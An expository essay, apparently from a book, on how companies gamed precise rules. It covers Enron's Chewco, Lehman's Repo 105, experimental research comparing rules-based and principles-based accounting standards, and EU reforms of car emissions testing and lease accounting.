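Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, set up an investment partnership called JEDI in 1993. Each put in $250 million, Enron in shares and CalPERS in cash, and they shared control, so Enron left JEDI out of its accounts. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership and agreed to buy out CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Unless someone else took over that share, Enron would have to record JEDI's debts as its own. Enron's finance staff created a buyer called Chewco and put an Enron employee, Michael Kopper, in charge of it.

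Chewco began with no equity. Two banks lent it the whole price, and Enron guaranteed the loans. Enron's staff knew that this did not meet the rules and planned to replace the loans before the end of the year, but they could not find outside investors. The new financing had three parts: a $240 million loan from Barclays that Enron guaranteed, a $132 million advance from JEDI itself, and $11.5 million described as equity, which was almost exactly 3 per cent of the total.

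Most of the equity was borrowed too. The Independent, a British newspaper, reported that Barclays provided $11.4 million in "equity loans" to two entities called Big River and Little River, which used the money to buy a stake in Chewco. Kopper and an associate, William Dodson, supplied the other $125,000. The documents called the loans "certificates" and "funding agreements", and the interest "yield", so that Enron could describe the money as equity. They also referred to a reserve fund for Barclays, but at first barred the bank from drawing on it if this would take Chewco's equity below 3 per cent.

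Money counted towards the 3 per cent only if the investor stood to lose it. A committee of Enron's board later found that Chewco's outside equity had fallen short by at least $6.6 million, more than half the required amount. Enron had left both Chewco and JEDI out of its accounts from 1997 until March 2001. When Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, re-examined the deal in the autumn of 2001, both concluded that leaving them out had been wrong. Enron announced in November that it would correct four years of accounts, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

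| Year | Profit first reported | Reduction after including Chewco and JEDI | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $153 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $91 million | $628 million |

Chewco broke the rule, but the committee could not establish whether this was a mistake or something worse, because several of the main participants refused to be interviewed. It noted that Enron had every reason to get the structure right, since another few million dollars of real equity would have kept hundreds of millions of dollars of debt off its balance sheet.

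Melone (2004), in *United States Accounting Standards*, defended the American system of detailed rules against critics who blamed it for the scandals. The Chewco case partly supports him, because applying the convention correctly would have put the debt on Enron's books. But if an outsider had really risked $11.5 million, Enron could probably have kept the same $711 million off its balance sheet without breaking the rules, though the committee found it unclear whether Kopper's job at Enron meant that Enron controlled Chewco.

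Enron could argue that its SPEs had a business purpose, because it needed money for real projects and sometimes found partners to share the risk. The SEC's staff accepted that a company may have a good reason to borrow, but they still called a deal accounting-motivated if the company chose a more complicated form of borrowing just to keep the debt out of its accounts while bearing virtually the same risks. They also warned that people who arrange such deals may be breaking securities law, and that following accounting rules does not prove good faith. Merrill Lynch paid $80 million, JPMorgan Chase $135 million and Citigroup $120 million to settle SEC charges over their dealings with Enron, although Citigroup's payment also covered another energy company, Dynegy.

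### Lehman's Repo 105

Investment banks raise much of their short-term money through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands over bonds for cash and agrees to take them back a few days later, repaying the cash with interest. This is a loan secured on the bonds, and the bank normally records it as one, keeping the bonds on its balance sheet and adding the debt.

Lehman also used a version it called Repo 105, in which it handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash. (For shares the figure was $108, and the bank called the deal Repo 108.) Shortly before the end of a quarter, it would go through the following steps:

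1. Lehman transferred the bonds and received the cash, agreeing to reverse the deal, usually after seven to ten days.
2. It recorded the transfer as a sale, so the bonds left its balance sheet and no new debt appeared.
3. It used the cash to repay other debts, which reduced its total assets and its total liabilities.
4. It drew up its quarterly balance sheet.
5. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed money elsewhere, repaid the cash with interest and put the bonds back on its balance sheet.

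A bank with $400 billion of assets and $25 billion of equity has a leverage ratio, or assets divided by equity, of 16. If it raises $50 billion through ordinary repos and uses the cash to repay other debts, it has replaced one debt with another and its leverage stays at 16. If it uses Repo 105 instead, its reported assets fall to $350 billion and its leverage falls to 14. In 2007, investors and rating agencies were pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage.

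The extra $5 of bonds allowed Lehman to call the loan a sale. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, explained in remarks quoted by the finance magazine Institutional Investor that accounting rules permitted sale treatment because the assets were worth 105 per cent or more of the cash. Under this reasoning, a bank that has received nearly enough cash to replace the bonds it handed over still effectively controls them, so it has not sold them. Lehman argued that $100 was not enough to replace $105 of bonds and that it had therefore given up control, even though it had agreed to take the bonds back the following week.

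Lehman also needed a lawyer's opinion that the transfer was a true sale. It could not find an American law firm to provide one, so it relied on an opinion under English law from Linklaters, a London firm. Lehman's American businesses sent their bonds to its London subsidiary, which carried out the deals for them.

Lehman had used Repo 105 since about 2001, and its managers set limits on it. In 2006 the limit for both versions was $22 billion. At the end of the quarter in August 2007, the bank had $36.4 billion of these deals outstanding. The total rose to $38.6 billion at the end of November, $49.1 billion at the end of February 2008 and $50.4 billion at the end of May, when it was about twice the limit of $25 billion then in place.

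Lehman's emails leave little doubt that it used Repo 105 to make its balance sheet look smaller. Four days before the end of the 2007 financial year, one manager asked a colleague to imagine meeting his balance-sheet target without Repo 105. In February 2008, another manager needed $2 billion taken off his group's balance sheet and wrote that the cost was "irrelevant". In April, Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president that June, described Repo 105 as "another drug we r on".

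Repo 105 gave Lehman short-term finance, which some former staff told Valukas was its business purpose. But it cost more than an ordinary repo, and Lehman could have used the same bonds to borrow from largely the same lenders in the ordinary way. Lehman's internal rules required staff to keep the amount during the month at about 80 per cent of the month-end figure, and limited month-end use to 120 per cent of the daily average. A former financial controller said the rules were there to ensure "a legitimate business purpose". Lehman did not follow them, and Valukas thought their only apparent use was to keep the deals from attracting attention.

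Investors could not adjust for Repo 105 as they could for leases, because Lehman never disclosed it. Its accounts stated that it treated repos as loans. In 2008, analysts repeatedly asked how the bank was reducing its leverage, and the chief financial officer, Erin Callan, said it was selling hard-to-sell assets. She did not mention the roughly $50 billion of mostly easy-to-sell bonds that Lehman would buy back within days. Rating agencies, regulators and Lehman's own board did not know about the practice either.

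Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with the accounting standard. He thought the answer made no difference to his main finding, that Lehman's failure to disclose the deals had made its accounts materially misleading. He found enough evidence to support legal claims against former chief executive Richard Fuld, three of Lehman's chief financial officers and its auditor, Ernst & Young. A court would still have had to decide whether those claims were right.

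## Experiments and surveys on precise rules against broad principles

Critics of American accounting thought the obvious remedy for the airlines' leases, Chewco and Repo 105 was to stop writing percentages into the standards. A standard could instead state a principle, for example that a company must record a lease as a purchase if the payments amount to substantially all of the asset's value. No adviser can promise that a lease will fall just short of "substantially all". But the first person to decide what those words mean is usually a finance executive who would prefer not to report the debt. An auditor or regulator who disagrees has to argue about judgement, which is harder than checking a sum.

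### The SEC staff's 2003 study

After Enron's collapse, Congress told SEC staff to study whether the United States should adopt "principles-based" accounting. The staff's report, which the SEC sent to Congress in July 2003, criticized both rules-based and principles-only standards.

Their main example of a bad rule concerned mergers. Under an older American standard, a company that bought another with its own shares could add the two sets of books together, a method called pooling of interests, if the deal met 12 criteria. Almost all of these were bright-line tests, such as a requirement to acquire at least 90 per cent of the target with shares. A company that failed any test had to record the target at the price it had paid.

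In the staff's illustration, a buyer pays $1,000 in shares for a company with a book value of $400 and earnings of $300 a year. With pooling, the buyer reports the whole $300, but without it the buyer must write off the extra $600 over six years and so reports only $200. Companies went to considerable trouble to qualify for pooling, even though the business and its cash are the same either way.

Accountants also kept asking for guidance on what each test meant, and the answers added more tests. By 2003 the lease rules filled 16 FASB statements and interpretations, nine technical bulletins and more than 30 rulings by a separate task force. Defenders of bright lines argue that they make accounts comparable, because everyone applies the same test. The staff called this comparability illusory, since almost identical deals can fall on either side of a line. They also argued that accountants still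 need judgement under detailed rules, to work out which exception applies.

The staff were equally wary of standards that state little more than a principle. American companies once had to record a loss when a long-lived asset, such as a factory, became "impaired", but no standard explained how to tell when it had. Two companies with identical factories could report different values, and a regulator would find it hard to hold either to account.

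SEC staff recommended a compromise between precise rules and broad principles, called objectives-oriented standards. Each standard would state its purpose and give enough guidance for accountants to apply it consistently, with few exceptions and no percentage tests. FASB agreed with the recommendations in July 2004, according to IAS Plus' *FASB response on principles-based accounting* (2004).

The staff's model was the standard that replaced pooling, which requires companies to treat every merger as a purchase. The example is slightly too favorable to the staff's approach, because companies stopped designing mergers to qualify for pooling when pooling was abolished, not because the rule was better worded. A standard-setter who still wants to treat some leases as rentals and others as purchases needs some way to separate the two.

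The staff also insisted that their approach would work only with rigorous enforcement, so that dishonest managers would find it costly and risky to mislead investors. Schantl and Wagenhofer's model suggests that such enforcement would be expensive. An investigator needs to know more about each project to enforce a principle than to enforce a precise rule, so on a fixed budget principles deter less. Kothari, Ramanna and Skinner (2010), in *Implications for GAAP from an Analysis of Positive Research in Accounting*, give a related reason for caution, arguing that accounts mainly help shareholders and lenders keep a check on managers and that the figures must therefore be verifiable.

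The 2003 study relies on argument, with little measurement to support it. The staff accepted that the benefits and costs were extremely difficult to assess and that nobody could test the new approach directly before adopting it, but they asserted in a footnote that the costs of bright lines inevitably outweigh the benefits.

### What auditors reported about their clients

Auditors see companies trying to get round both precise and broad standards. In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. They asked about clients the auditors believed had tried to manage their earnings, meaning to choose accounting that produces the result managers want. The auditors described 515 attempts, about two each.

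The researchers recorded whether the relevant standard was precise and whether the client had structured the transaction around it, as an airline does when it shortens a lease. The comparisons in the table are within each row.

| | Client structured the transaction | Client did not |
|---|---|---|
| Precise standard | More attempts; auditors less likely to require a correction | Fewer attempts; auditors more likely to require a correction |
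| Imprecise standard | Fewer attempts; auditors more likely to require a correction | More attempts; auditors less likely to require a correction |

Managers tended to get round a precise standard by changing the deal and a vague one by interpreting the words. Both methods often worked.

Mark Nelson, one of the three researchers, discussed the reasons in a review of the field, *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002). He explains that auditors were usually reluctant to challenge a client that clearly met precise criteria, even when the standard warned that the criteria did not apply in all circumstances. A client that had not arranged its deal to fit was in a much weaker position, because the auditor could point to the rule. Auditors often thought that these clients had not known about the rule. Nelson also cites a survey by Gibbins and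 colleagues, in which 93 audit partners reported that unambiguous standards gave them more power in negotiations.

Nelson and his colleagues think that structuring was rare under vague standards because managers could not be sure it would pay. For illustration, suppose that redesigning a deal costs $300,000 and keeping the debt off the balance sheet is worth $1 million to the company. If the auditor is certain to accept the result, the company gains $700,000. If the chance of acceptance is only one in four, the expected benefit is $250,000, so the company is better off leaving the deal alone.

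The survey cannot establish which kind of standard leads to more distortion overall. It covers only the attempts that auditors at one firm noticed, remembered and were willing to describe. Some may also have left out a lease at 89 per cent because they thought it was simply good planning.

### Lease decisions in experiments

An experiment can isolate the effect of a standard's wording by giving everyone the same case and changing only the standard. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments in which chief financial officers (CFOs) decided how to report a lease. CFOs given the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in the way that suited the company. They also agreed with one another more often, contrary to the usual objection that everyone will interpret principles differently.

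Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), an article from an economic consultancy, puts the number of executives at nearly 100 and suggests that they may have feared litigation. An executive with a lease at 89.8 per cent can defend it by pointing to the 90 per cent test. Under a principle, the executive has to explain to an auditor, a regulator or a court why the lease is not really a purchase. Participants' answers to the researchers' follow-up questions support this explanation, according to Hunter, Rose and colleagues in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*.

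Several other experiments had similar results. *Effects of the type of accounting standards and motivation* reports that 96 senior accounting students chose aggressive lease accounting more often under rules when they had a motive to do so. Hunter and colleagues also describe a 2004 experiment by Psaros and Trotman on whether a company should include another business in its accounts, the central question in the Enron case. Slightly more participants left the business out when they had rules to apply.

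A 2018 experiment by Peytcheva used the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, and gave participants a financial incentive to call it a rabbit. When the picture was fairly clear, it made no difference whether participants were given rules or principles. When the picture was more ambiguous, fewer people gave the profitable answer under principles. The task leaves out almost everything that makes accounting difficult, but the result suggests that the effect isn't limited to leases.

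In *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, Jamal and Tan (2010) gave experienced financial managers a reason to keep a lease off the balance sheet. They varied whether the accounting standard was a precise rule or a broad principle, and whether the auditor cared about principles, cared about rules, or tended to side with the client. Under the precise rule, the type of auditor made no difference to how managers reported the lease. Under the principle, managers were least likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet when the auditor cared about principles. Jamal and Tan concluded that broader standards would probably improve reporting only if auditors changed their outlook too.

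### How people stretch vague standards

Tax preparers have the same latitude, and in two experiments published in 1995, Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson tested how they use it by comparing a vague verbal standard with a stricter numerical one. Preparers who wanted to take an aggressive position interpreted the wording of the verbal standard generously. They could not do that with the numerical standard, so they interpreted the evidence generously instead, and their decisions were equally aggressive under both standards.

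Suppose a preparer may claim a deduction only if it has at least a 40 per cent chance of surviving a challenge. A cautious preparer might put the chance at 30 per cent, but one who wants to please the client can look again at a helpful court case and raise the estimate to 45. The preparer is comparing an exact threshold with a number that is a matter of opinion. Companies did much the same with leases when they chose an interest rate of 8.1 instead of 8 per cent.

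Auditors can stretch a vague standard in either direction. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) asked auditors to apply a standard that depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated". For some auditors, deciding that it could would justify the aggressive accounting treatment, and for others it would justify the cautious one. The researchers also varied how risky the client was for the audit firm. Auditors allowed the aggressive treatment when the risk was moderate and required the cautious one when it was high, and in both cases they interpreted the phrase to support their choice.

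Vague words can also cause honest disagreement. Nelson's review cites a finding by Amer and colleagues that audit managers attached quite different probabilities to the terms in one American standard. The managers also interpreted "probable" differently depending on the context. This may be consistent with the agreement that Agoglia and colleagues found among CFOs. If a principle makes most executives cautious about one lease, they will give the same answer even if they would disagree about what the principle means elsewhere.

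### Who has to justify the decision

The lease experiments suggest that vague standards restrain executives, while the tax experiments found them no better than numerical thresholds. The kind of number involved may explain part of the difference. Once the interest rate and the machine's life are settled, a lease either reaches 90 per cent or it doesn't, and a CFO on the right side has a complete defence. A tax preparer must estimate the chance of winning a dispute, which leaves more room to adjust the estimate but provides no complete defence.

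The effect of a principle also depends on who is making the decision. In an experiment on whether a company could add interest to the cost of an asset instead of deducting it from profit, Braun, Haynes and colleagues (2015), in *Principles-based vs. rules-based accounting standards*, found that auditors were more likely to accept the client's treatment under a principle than under a precise rule. This was the opposite of earlier results with leases. The difference would make sense if the side that has to justify itself is at a disadvantage. An executive who relies on a principle worries about being challenged, while an auditor who wants to challenge the executive has no number to cite.

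Fear of a challenge depends on who might make one, but experiments conflict on whether this matters under precise standards or under principles. Agoglia and colleagues found that a strong audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's accounts) made CFOs less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the principle. Jamal and Tan found that auditors' outlook mattered only under the principle.

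These results may be compatible, because committees and auditors have different jobs. An auditor mainly decides whether the accounting complies, and under a precise rule a lease at 89.8 per cent passes. Directors can still object to it. Under a principle, CFOs who already feared regulators may have been so cautious that a strong committee made little difference, while the auditor's attitude still affected what the company could report. No single experiment varied both committee strength and the auditor's attitude, so this is a guess.

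Paying executives for long-term performance can reverse the effect. Hunter and colleagues gave a lease case to 135 people who prepare company accounts, more than half of them CFOs. When incentives rewarded short-term performance, the precise standard led to reports that made current profit look better, as in the earlier experiments. Under long-term incentives, it led to lower reported profit than the principle did. Hunter and colleagues had expected executives with long-term incentives to worry less about regulators and more about the company's own goals. Reporting lower profit isn't always more honest, since a company can understate its profit to make later years look better.

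Auditors may also be too easily satisfied that they have justified a decision. Nelson cites a study by Kennedy and colleagues in which auditors considered their choices more justifiable if they had consulted another partner, whether or not they followed that partner's advice.

### What a hypothetical lease can show

A difference between groups in a well-run experiment is good evidence that the wording of a standard can change decisions. Nelson warns that such experiments show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. If 30 per cent fewer CFOs chose to hide a lease in an experiment, the number of real leases kept off balance sheets would not necessarily fall by 30 per cent.

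CFOs who fill in a questionnaire will not lose a bonus or face a lawsuit over their answers, and they may prefer to look respectable in front of researchers. They decide alone, without the lawyers, bankers and auditors who would be involved in a real lease. The terms of the case are also usually already written, so participants decide only how to report it, whereas real companies can change the terms. An experiment that takes less than an hour can't show how an industry of advisers would interpret a principle over the next 30 years.

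Data on real companies offer a partial check. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins and colleagues, 2012) compared the lease accounting of some of the world's 500 largest companies from 2007 to 2009, matching companies that used the American standard, with its percentage tests, to companies that used the international one, which had no such tests. The results were consistent with those of Agoglia and colleagues.

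Real executives made these decisions with real money at stake, but they were not randomly assigned a standard. Companies that use American rules differ from the rest in other ways, including the courts and regulators they face. The comparison may also understate the effect of removing the percentages if accountants using the international standard still treated "substantially all" as 90 per cent.

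## What happened after regulators changed the emissions and accounting rules

Since 2017 the European Union has tested new cars on the road as well as in the laboratory, and it has replaced its old fuel test. From 2019, new accounting standards put most leases on companies' balance sheets. These reforms provide less clean evidence than an experiment that varies one sentence of a standard for a hypothetical lease, because every carmaker or company faced the new rule at about the same time and other things were changing too. But the evidence covers millions of real cars and contracts, and in most cases it shows how firms responded.

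### Testing new diesels on the road

Work on Europe's on-road emissions test began years before the Volkswagen scandal, though people often describe the test as a response to it. According to the European Commission (2017), the Commission set up a working group in January 2011, and its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published feasibility studies in 2011 and 2013.

For the test, a technician attaches a portable analyser to the car's exhaust and drives on public roads in ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, dividing the distance about equally between town, country and motorway. Normal conditions are air temperatures of 0 to 30°C and altitudes of up to 700 metres. The rules also allow tests at −7 to 35°C and up to 1,300 metres, but the tester divides emissions produced in those extended conditions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit.

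On-road tests make two older methods of passing much less useful. Software that recognises the laboratory's fixed pattern of speeds doesn't help when the car must also keep its emissions low in traffic. A diesel whose emissions controls weaken in the cold could pass in a warm laboratory and still fail on a road at 5°C.

Portable analysers are less accurate than laboratory equipment, so regulators let a car emit somewhat more on the road. They multiply the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor". The European Union introduced the requirement in two steps to give manufacturers time to adapt, starting with a factor of 2.1, and later tightened it again. For a Euro 6 diesel, whose laboratory limit is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, the factors allowed the following amounts:

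| New models from | All new cars from | Factor | NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | January 2021 | 1.43 (originally 1.5) | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | September 2024 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued over the factors, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to loosen the legal limit in this way. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in January 2022 because it found that the cities were not entitled to sue. The factors therefore remained in place without a final ruling on whether the Commission could set them.

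According to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), a single test before a model goes on sale cannot cover the full range of traffic and weather, so authorities also need to test cars already in service. A 2018 law made these checks compulsory from September 2020. Each member state must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered there the year before. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. The law was meant to correct a weakness of the old system, in which one country's approval was valid everywhere and the manufacturer paid the test facility. But when EU auditors looked at how three member states supervised carbon dioxide ratings, they found that authorities in two had not carried out the required checks on manufacturers.

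### Nitrogen oxides before and after

In 2014 the ICCT, which had commissioned the road tests of Volkswagens in California, reported that Euro 6 diesels on the road emitted an average of about seven times the legal NOx limit. Some of these cars later received new software, which helped less than a new design would have. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, tested several Porsche Cayennes on the road in 2019. Two emitted 3.6 and 4.2 times the limit. Another, tested after an update that the German authorities had ordered, still emitted 2.4 times the limit, or 191 mg/km. These results give only a rough idea of what an update can do, because the group campaigns against diesel and measured only a few cars, on different days.

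Diesels approved since the on-road limit took effect are much cleaner, according to measurements from portable analysers and from roadside instruments that use beams of light to measure the exhaust of passing cars. Manufacturers achieved this largely with better AdBlue systems, which remove NOx on the road as well as in the laboratory. The on-road test probably accounts for much of the improvement, because the laboratory limit for Euro 6 diesels was the same before and after the test arrived. But the Volkswagen scandal, lawsuits and the threat of city driving bans were also pushing manufacturers to cut emissions. The test's effect is hard to isolate because no group of similar cars was free of all these pressures.

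The test still doesn't cover all driving conditions. An engineer knows that no official trip will take place at −10°C or last only ten minutes, and can tune a car accordingly. But the car now has to be clean in a much wider range of conditions, so fewer journeys fall outside it.

### Making carmakers describe their software

Europe had banned defeat devices but, unlike the United States, had not attached a disclosure requirement to the ban. From 2016 it required manufacturers to declare their "auxiliary emission strategies", settings that replace or modify the normal emission controls in particular conditions, such as cold weather.

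National authorities applied the first version of the requirement in different ways, so the European Union added a common format for the documents and a common method of assessing them. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/xxx*, a draft of the disclosure rules, required a manufacturer to declare that the car had no defeat device outside the legal exceptions and to describe the car's emission-control strategies, whether in software or hardware.

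Later European Union rules gave other authorities, technical services and third parties access to a formal set of documents. They also provided for cars to signal when an auxiliary strategy is active. This should help a tester who gets a high reading on the road tell a declared cold-weather setting from a fault or something undeclared. California's officials spent well over a year trying to make that distinction with Volkswagen's diesels. The signal depends on the manufacturer's software, though, so a company prepared to hide a strategy could also leave it out of the signal.

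### The new laboratory test for fuel

The EU replaced its fuel test with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), starting with new models in September 2017 and extending it to all new cars a year later. The new test is longer, with faster acceleration, less idling and much tighter rules on preparing the car. Under the old test, a manufacturer could test one version of a model and apply the result to versions that emitted up to 4 per cent more carbon dioxide. Under WLTP, the manufacturer normally tests the versions that need the most and the least energy, then calculates a separate figure for every car in between, allowing for its weight, tyres and optional equipment.

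Some cars registered in 2018 had ratings from the old test and others from the new one, WLTP, so researchers could compare the two. In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, a report for the ICCT, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) used fuel records that German drivers had entered on the website Spritmonitor. Cars from that year emitted 30 per cent more on the road than their ratings under the old test, but only about 8 per cent more than their ratings under WLTP.

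The rule change gave buyers more accurate emissions figures but did not make the cars cleaner. A car that emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on the road would have been rated at about 115 with the old gap between rated and road emissions, and at about 139 with the new one. Manufacturers lost most of what they had gained from taping seams and over-inflating tyres for the test.

### An incentive to start high

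Changing the test created a problem with the targets. The EU had set a limit of 95 g/km for 2020 under the old test, and it needed an equivalent under the new one. It decided to use the ratio between the two sets of results for cars sold in 2020. In simplified form:

Starting value = 95 × (average WLTP result in 2020 ÷ average old-test result in 2020)

The 2025 target was 15 per cent below that starting value, and the 2030 target was later set at 55 per cent below it. Manufacturers still had to meet the 2020 limit under the old test. They therefore had a reason to get a low result on the old test and a high result on the new one, since both would raise the ratio of new to old results and loosen every later target.

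By 2018 the Commission had evidence that manufacturers were inflating their WLTP figures. *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, quotes a Commission paper based on about 100 approved models. Manufacturers declared WLTP figures that were on average 4.5 per cent higher than those they had measured, and up to 13 per cent higher for some models. Some of the measured figures also looked inflated, by about 5 per cent. Testers had started with a depleted battery, so that the engine burned extra fuel to charge it, or had switched off the system that stops the engine when the car is stationary. Manufacturers denied any trickery.

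The rules barred manufacturers from declaring less than they had measured but set no upper limit, so declaring a high figure was legal. A cautious manufacturer also has an innocent reason to declare a little more, because its cars must later pass production checks. The rules require a margin of 1 per cent after a single test, falling to zero after three.

The EU decided to calculate the 2025 and 2030 targets from measured rather than declared values. *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023), the JRC report that did the calculation, used data on more than 11 million cars registered in 2020. Declared values were on average 4.8 per cent above measured ones. The margin was below 2 per cent at Hyundai and Kia but above 6 per cent at SEAT and Ford's German company, so caution about production checks is unlikely to explain the whole gap.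 The measured values gave a starting value of 110.1 g/km and a 2025 target of 93.6 g/km. A starting value 4.8 per cent higher would have given a target of about 98 g/km.

The correction came too late for the 2021 to 2024 targets. The EU had already tied them to declared values, which made them looser than they would have been with measured values.

T&E argued that carmakers must have colluded, because a company that inflated its ratings alone would have left its customers paying higher car taxes than its rivals' customers. Collusion is possible, but the rule gave each manufacturer a reason to act alone. Each manufacturer's targets for 2021 to 2024 depended on its own ratio, or on that of the group it had joined for compliance, so a company that declared high figures kept much of the benefit.

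A manufacturer could still have tested with a flat battery if the rules had relied on measured values. In December 2018 the Commission tightened the procedure for converting results between the two tests. According to ICCT's *On the way to “real-world” CO2 values*, an earlier paper in the same series, this was meant to remove the incentive to widen the difference between them. The change seems to have helped. In 2018 T&E compared five models and found WLTP results 36 per cent higher than old-test results, when it had expected them to be 10 to 15 per cent higher. Suarez and colleagues found a difference of 15.7 per cent between measured WLTP results and old-test ratings across the 2020 fleet.

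### What on-board fuel monitors recorded

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a device that records how much fuel they burn and how far they travel. Manufacturers must collect the readings, either remotely or when a car comes in for repair, and since 2023 member states have also gathered them at periodic inspections. Owners can refuse to share their readings. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset covers about 9 million cars and 900,000 vans registered from 2021 to 2024.

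Díaz and colleagues found that petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that drivers cannot plug in, emitted 18 per cent more on the road than the official figure if registered in 2021 and 19 per cent more if registered in 2023. The gap was smaller in the German drivers' records, at 11 to 12 per cent, probably because they mostly cover private cars, and company cars tend to have a larger gap. The monitors covered 42 per cent of the 2021 cars but only 13 per cent of the 2023 ones, so the later figure is less certain.

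The gap is growing more slowly under WLTP than it did under the old test. In German records it rose from 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 to about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016, or more than two percentage points a year. Under WLTP it rose by about 1.5 points in total between 2021 and 2023, and German records suggest that it stopped rising in 2024. In 2018 T&E cited a forecast of 23 per cent for 2020 and 31 per cent for 2025, and the 2020 figure was too high. But the targets hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, so manufacturers were under little new pressure. Data on cars registered in 2025, when the limit fell by 15 per cent, will be a better test of WLTP.

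The gap varies a lot by brand, averaging 9 per cent for Toyota and 26 per cent for both Renault and Fiat. But Toyota had one of the widest gaps in the Dutch fuel-card data from the old test. A large gap may still have innocent causes. *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, a JRC study of on-board data from 7.7 million cars, found that technical, behavioural and geographical factors all affect how much carbon dioxide a car emits on the road.

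Even a fairly realistic test has not made new combustion cars burn much less fuel. Official average emissions from all new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that actual emissions fell by 15 per cent. Most of the actual reduction came from sales of battery-electric cars. Excluding them, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and actual emissions by only 1 per cent.

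For now, a manufacturer pays no penalty if the gap between its cars' official and real-world emissions widens. EU law asks the European Commission to assess by 2026 whether it can use on-board data to correct each manufacturer's figures from 2030, and Díaz and colleagues argue that the corrections could start in 2027. The Commission also requires national authorities to check cars' official carbon dioxide values by testing cars in service.

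### Plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery that drivers charge from the mains and a combustion engine, account for most of the remaining false reduction. Their official rating depends on an assumption about how often people drive on electricity:

Official rating = (electric share × emissions in electric mode) + (engine share × emissions in engine mode)

Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 160 g/km when it runs on its engine and nothing when it runs on its battery. If the rules assume that drivers cover 85 per cent of their distance on electricity, the car's rating is 24 g/km. If drivers actually cover 25 per cent that way, the car emits 120 g/km on average, five times its rating.

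Real-world results are about as bad. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265 per cent more than their ratings, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401 per cent more. According to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, which used EEA data on 220,000 cars, plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 g/km on the road against an official 24, while ordinary combustion cars averaged 169. The official figure for the 2024 plug-in hybrids was 15 per cent lower than for the 2023 ones, but their actual emissions were 5 per cent higher.

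Carmakers can lower a plug-in hybrid's rating without taping the seams of a test car or hiding software in it. The formula assumes that a car with a longer electric range will spend more time on its battery, so a bigger battery lowers the rating even if the driver never plugs the car in. Some drivers have little reason to plug in, such as employees whose company pays for petrol but not for electricity at home.

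Manufacturers gain from the error whatever its cause. Öko-Institut (2025), a German research institute, reports that plug-in hybrids contribute significantly to manufacturers' compliance with fleet limits. From 2025 to 2029, manufacturers can also earn a looser target by selling enough cars rated at 50 g/km or less, and a plug-in hybrid rated at 24 g/km counts towards this. For 2021 to 2023, including plug-in hybrids raised the average gap across the market from 18 to 47 per cent. At Volvo, which sold a particularly high share of them, it raised the gap to 163 per cent.

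The EU planned to make the assumed electric share more realistic in two steps, in 2025 and 2027. T&E reports that the manufacturers' association, ACEA, wants the EU to cancel the second step. EU governments expected to debate the car standards on 12 October 2026, and the European Parliament was due to vote in November.

### Leases under the new standards

Accounting standard-setters removed most of the advantage of operating leases instead of trying to define them better. The international standard, IFRS 16, and the American one, ASC 842, took effect for large companies around the start of 2019. A company that leases an asset now records the right to use it and a matching liability, with few exceptions.

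The American standard still divides leases into finance leases and operating leases. The tests include whether a lease runs for a "major part" of the asset's life and whether the payments amount to "substantially all" of its value. The accompanying guidance still gives 75 and 90 per cent as one reasonable approach, so a company can still arrange a lease at 89 per cent to have it classed as an operating lease, but doing so now makes much less difference to its balance sheet. Raising the annual payment on a $1 million machine from $225,000 to $226,000 could put more than $900,000 of debt on the balance sheet under the old standard, but adds $3,992 under the new one.

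The type of lease still affects when a company reports the cost, because expenses under a finance lease are higher in the early years. It may also matter to lenders whose loan agreements do not count operating lease liabilities as debt. IFRS 16 removed the distinction for the company renting the asset.

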